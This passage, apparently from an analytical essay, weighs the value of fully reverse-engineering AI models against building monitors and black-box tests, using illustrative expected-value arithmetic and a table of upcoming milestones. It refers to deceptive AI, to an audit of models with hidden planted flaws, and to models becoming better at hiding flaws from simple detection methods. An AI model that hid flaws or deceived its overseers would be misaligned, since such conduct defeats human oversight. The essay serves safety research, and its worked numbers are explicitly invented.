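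where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these chances are 50%, 10% and 40%. Their product is 2%. If catching the failure is worth as much as 50,000 years of a researcher's work, the expected benefit is 1,000 researcher-years. A team of 100 people working for five years costs 500, so the bet pays for itself twice over.

The same people could instead do other work, such as building better monitors or more realistic tests. If that work would reduce the chance of the same disaster by 3 percentage points, its benefit is 1,500 researcher-years, which makes it the better choice. But if reverse-engineering has a 20% rather than a 10% chance of maturing in time, its benefit doubles to 2,000 and reverse-engineering is better. Nobody can estimate that chance to within a factor of two, so this calculation can't settle whether the bet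 is worthwhile, but it does show which disagreements would change the answer.

It also shows why "all or nothing" is the wrong choice. The first few researchers on a problem usually achieve more per person than the later ones. Suppose 20 people would give reverse-engineering a 6% chance of maturing in time and another 80 would raise it to 10%, while the alternative work gains equally from each person:

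| Researchers | Benefit from reverse-engineering | Benefit from the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 600 | 300 |
| Next 80 | 400 | 1,200 |

The best plan is to put 20 people on reverse-engineering and 80 on the alternative, for a total of 1,800. This is more than either programme would achieve with all 100.

The disagreement is mostly about what share of researchers should work on complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind argues that the next researcher to join the field should probably do pragmatic work, but it does not argue that reverse-engineering should end. It also says it is hard to tell whether too many people are working on complete reverse-engineering, since much of the field does other kinds of curiosity-driven science.

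Timing affects the calculation more than anything else. The team considers artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) likely enough within two to five years that it especially values research that produces useful results by then. A ten-year programme would finish too late unless AI agents did much of the work. The 10% chance that the programme matures in time might be an average of 2% if such systems come soon and 18% if they come late. For a funder who cares mainly about the early case, the relevant figure is 2%, which reduces the benefit to 200 researcher-years, fewer than the programme would use.

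Other considerations favour the bet. The sum leaves out the useful tools that reverse-engineers produce along the way, and the alternatives may be worth less than they seem. Nanda's doubts in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* also apply to black-box methods, which he doesn't expect to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence without a major breakthrough. Ngo is unsure whether much other safety work does more good than harm, but he considers mechanistic interpretability one of the two robustly good areas. Shah thinks the other work substantially reduces risk overall. If Ngo is right, the 1,500 in the example is too high, perhaps by a lot.

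### What to watch for

Several possible results should change people's minds, though few of them have a date:

| Question | Would count for the bet | Would count against it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a method that reads the weights beat sampling in the White-Box Estimation Challenge? | A mechanistic method wins Phase 2 | Sampling wins again | Winners due on 15 November 2026 |
| Can anyone fully explain AlgZoo's 432-parameter network? | An estimate of its accuracy from the weights that matches sampling | Continued failure after serious attempts | None |
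| Can researchers make an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1? | Its explanations pass strict tests | Scores stay at zero | None, though Gao expects much more progress in "the next few years" |
| Does a mechanistic explanation find hidden flaws that simple methods miss? | It does so repeatedly, against strong baselines | Simple methods keep finding flaws as models get better at hiding them | None |
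| Is there an "MRI for AI"? | It works by tracing mechanisms | It never arrives, or works without them | 2030 to 2035 |

The estimation challenge will produce results first, but they will be the least informative because its networks are random. The last row can't be scored until someone defines "MRI for AI". According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Amodei was optimistic in April 2025 about having one within five to ten years. They note that a real MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. A scanner for AI might likewise consist of very good probes, in which case its success would support the critics.

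Researchers could begin testing for hidden flaws now. In the audit of 56 models, the best tool barely improved on ordinary chat for the hardest targets, so those models already contain known flaws that simple methods often miss. One team could trace mechanisms in them while another tried to improve the simple methods, with both publishing their predictions first. Circuit tracing may not be ready for these models, which have 70 billion parameters. A failure would be weak evidence about what reverse-engineering can do in the long run, but direct evidence against its being ready soon.

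The long run also has an approximate deadline. The commenter who called some ambitious programmes promising in December 2025 gave them ten years and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. If researchers have had both by the end of 2035 and still can't explain a model like GPT-1, anyone who accepted that timetable should stop calling those programmes promising.
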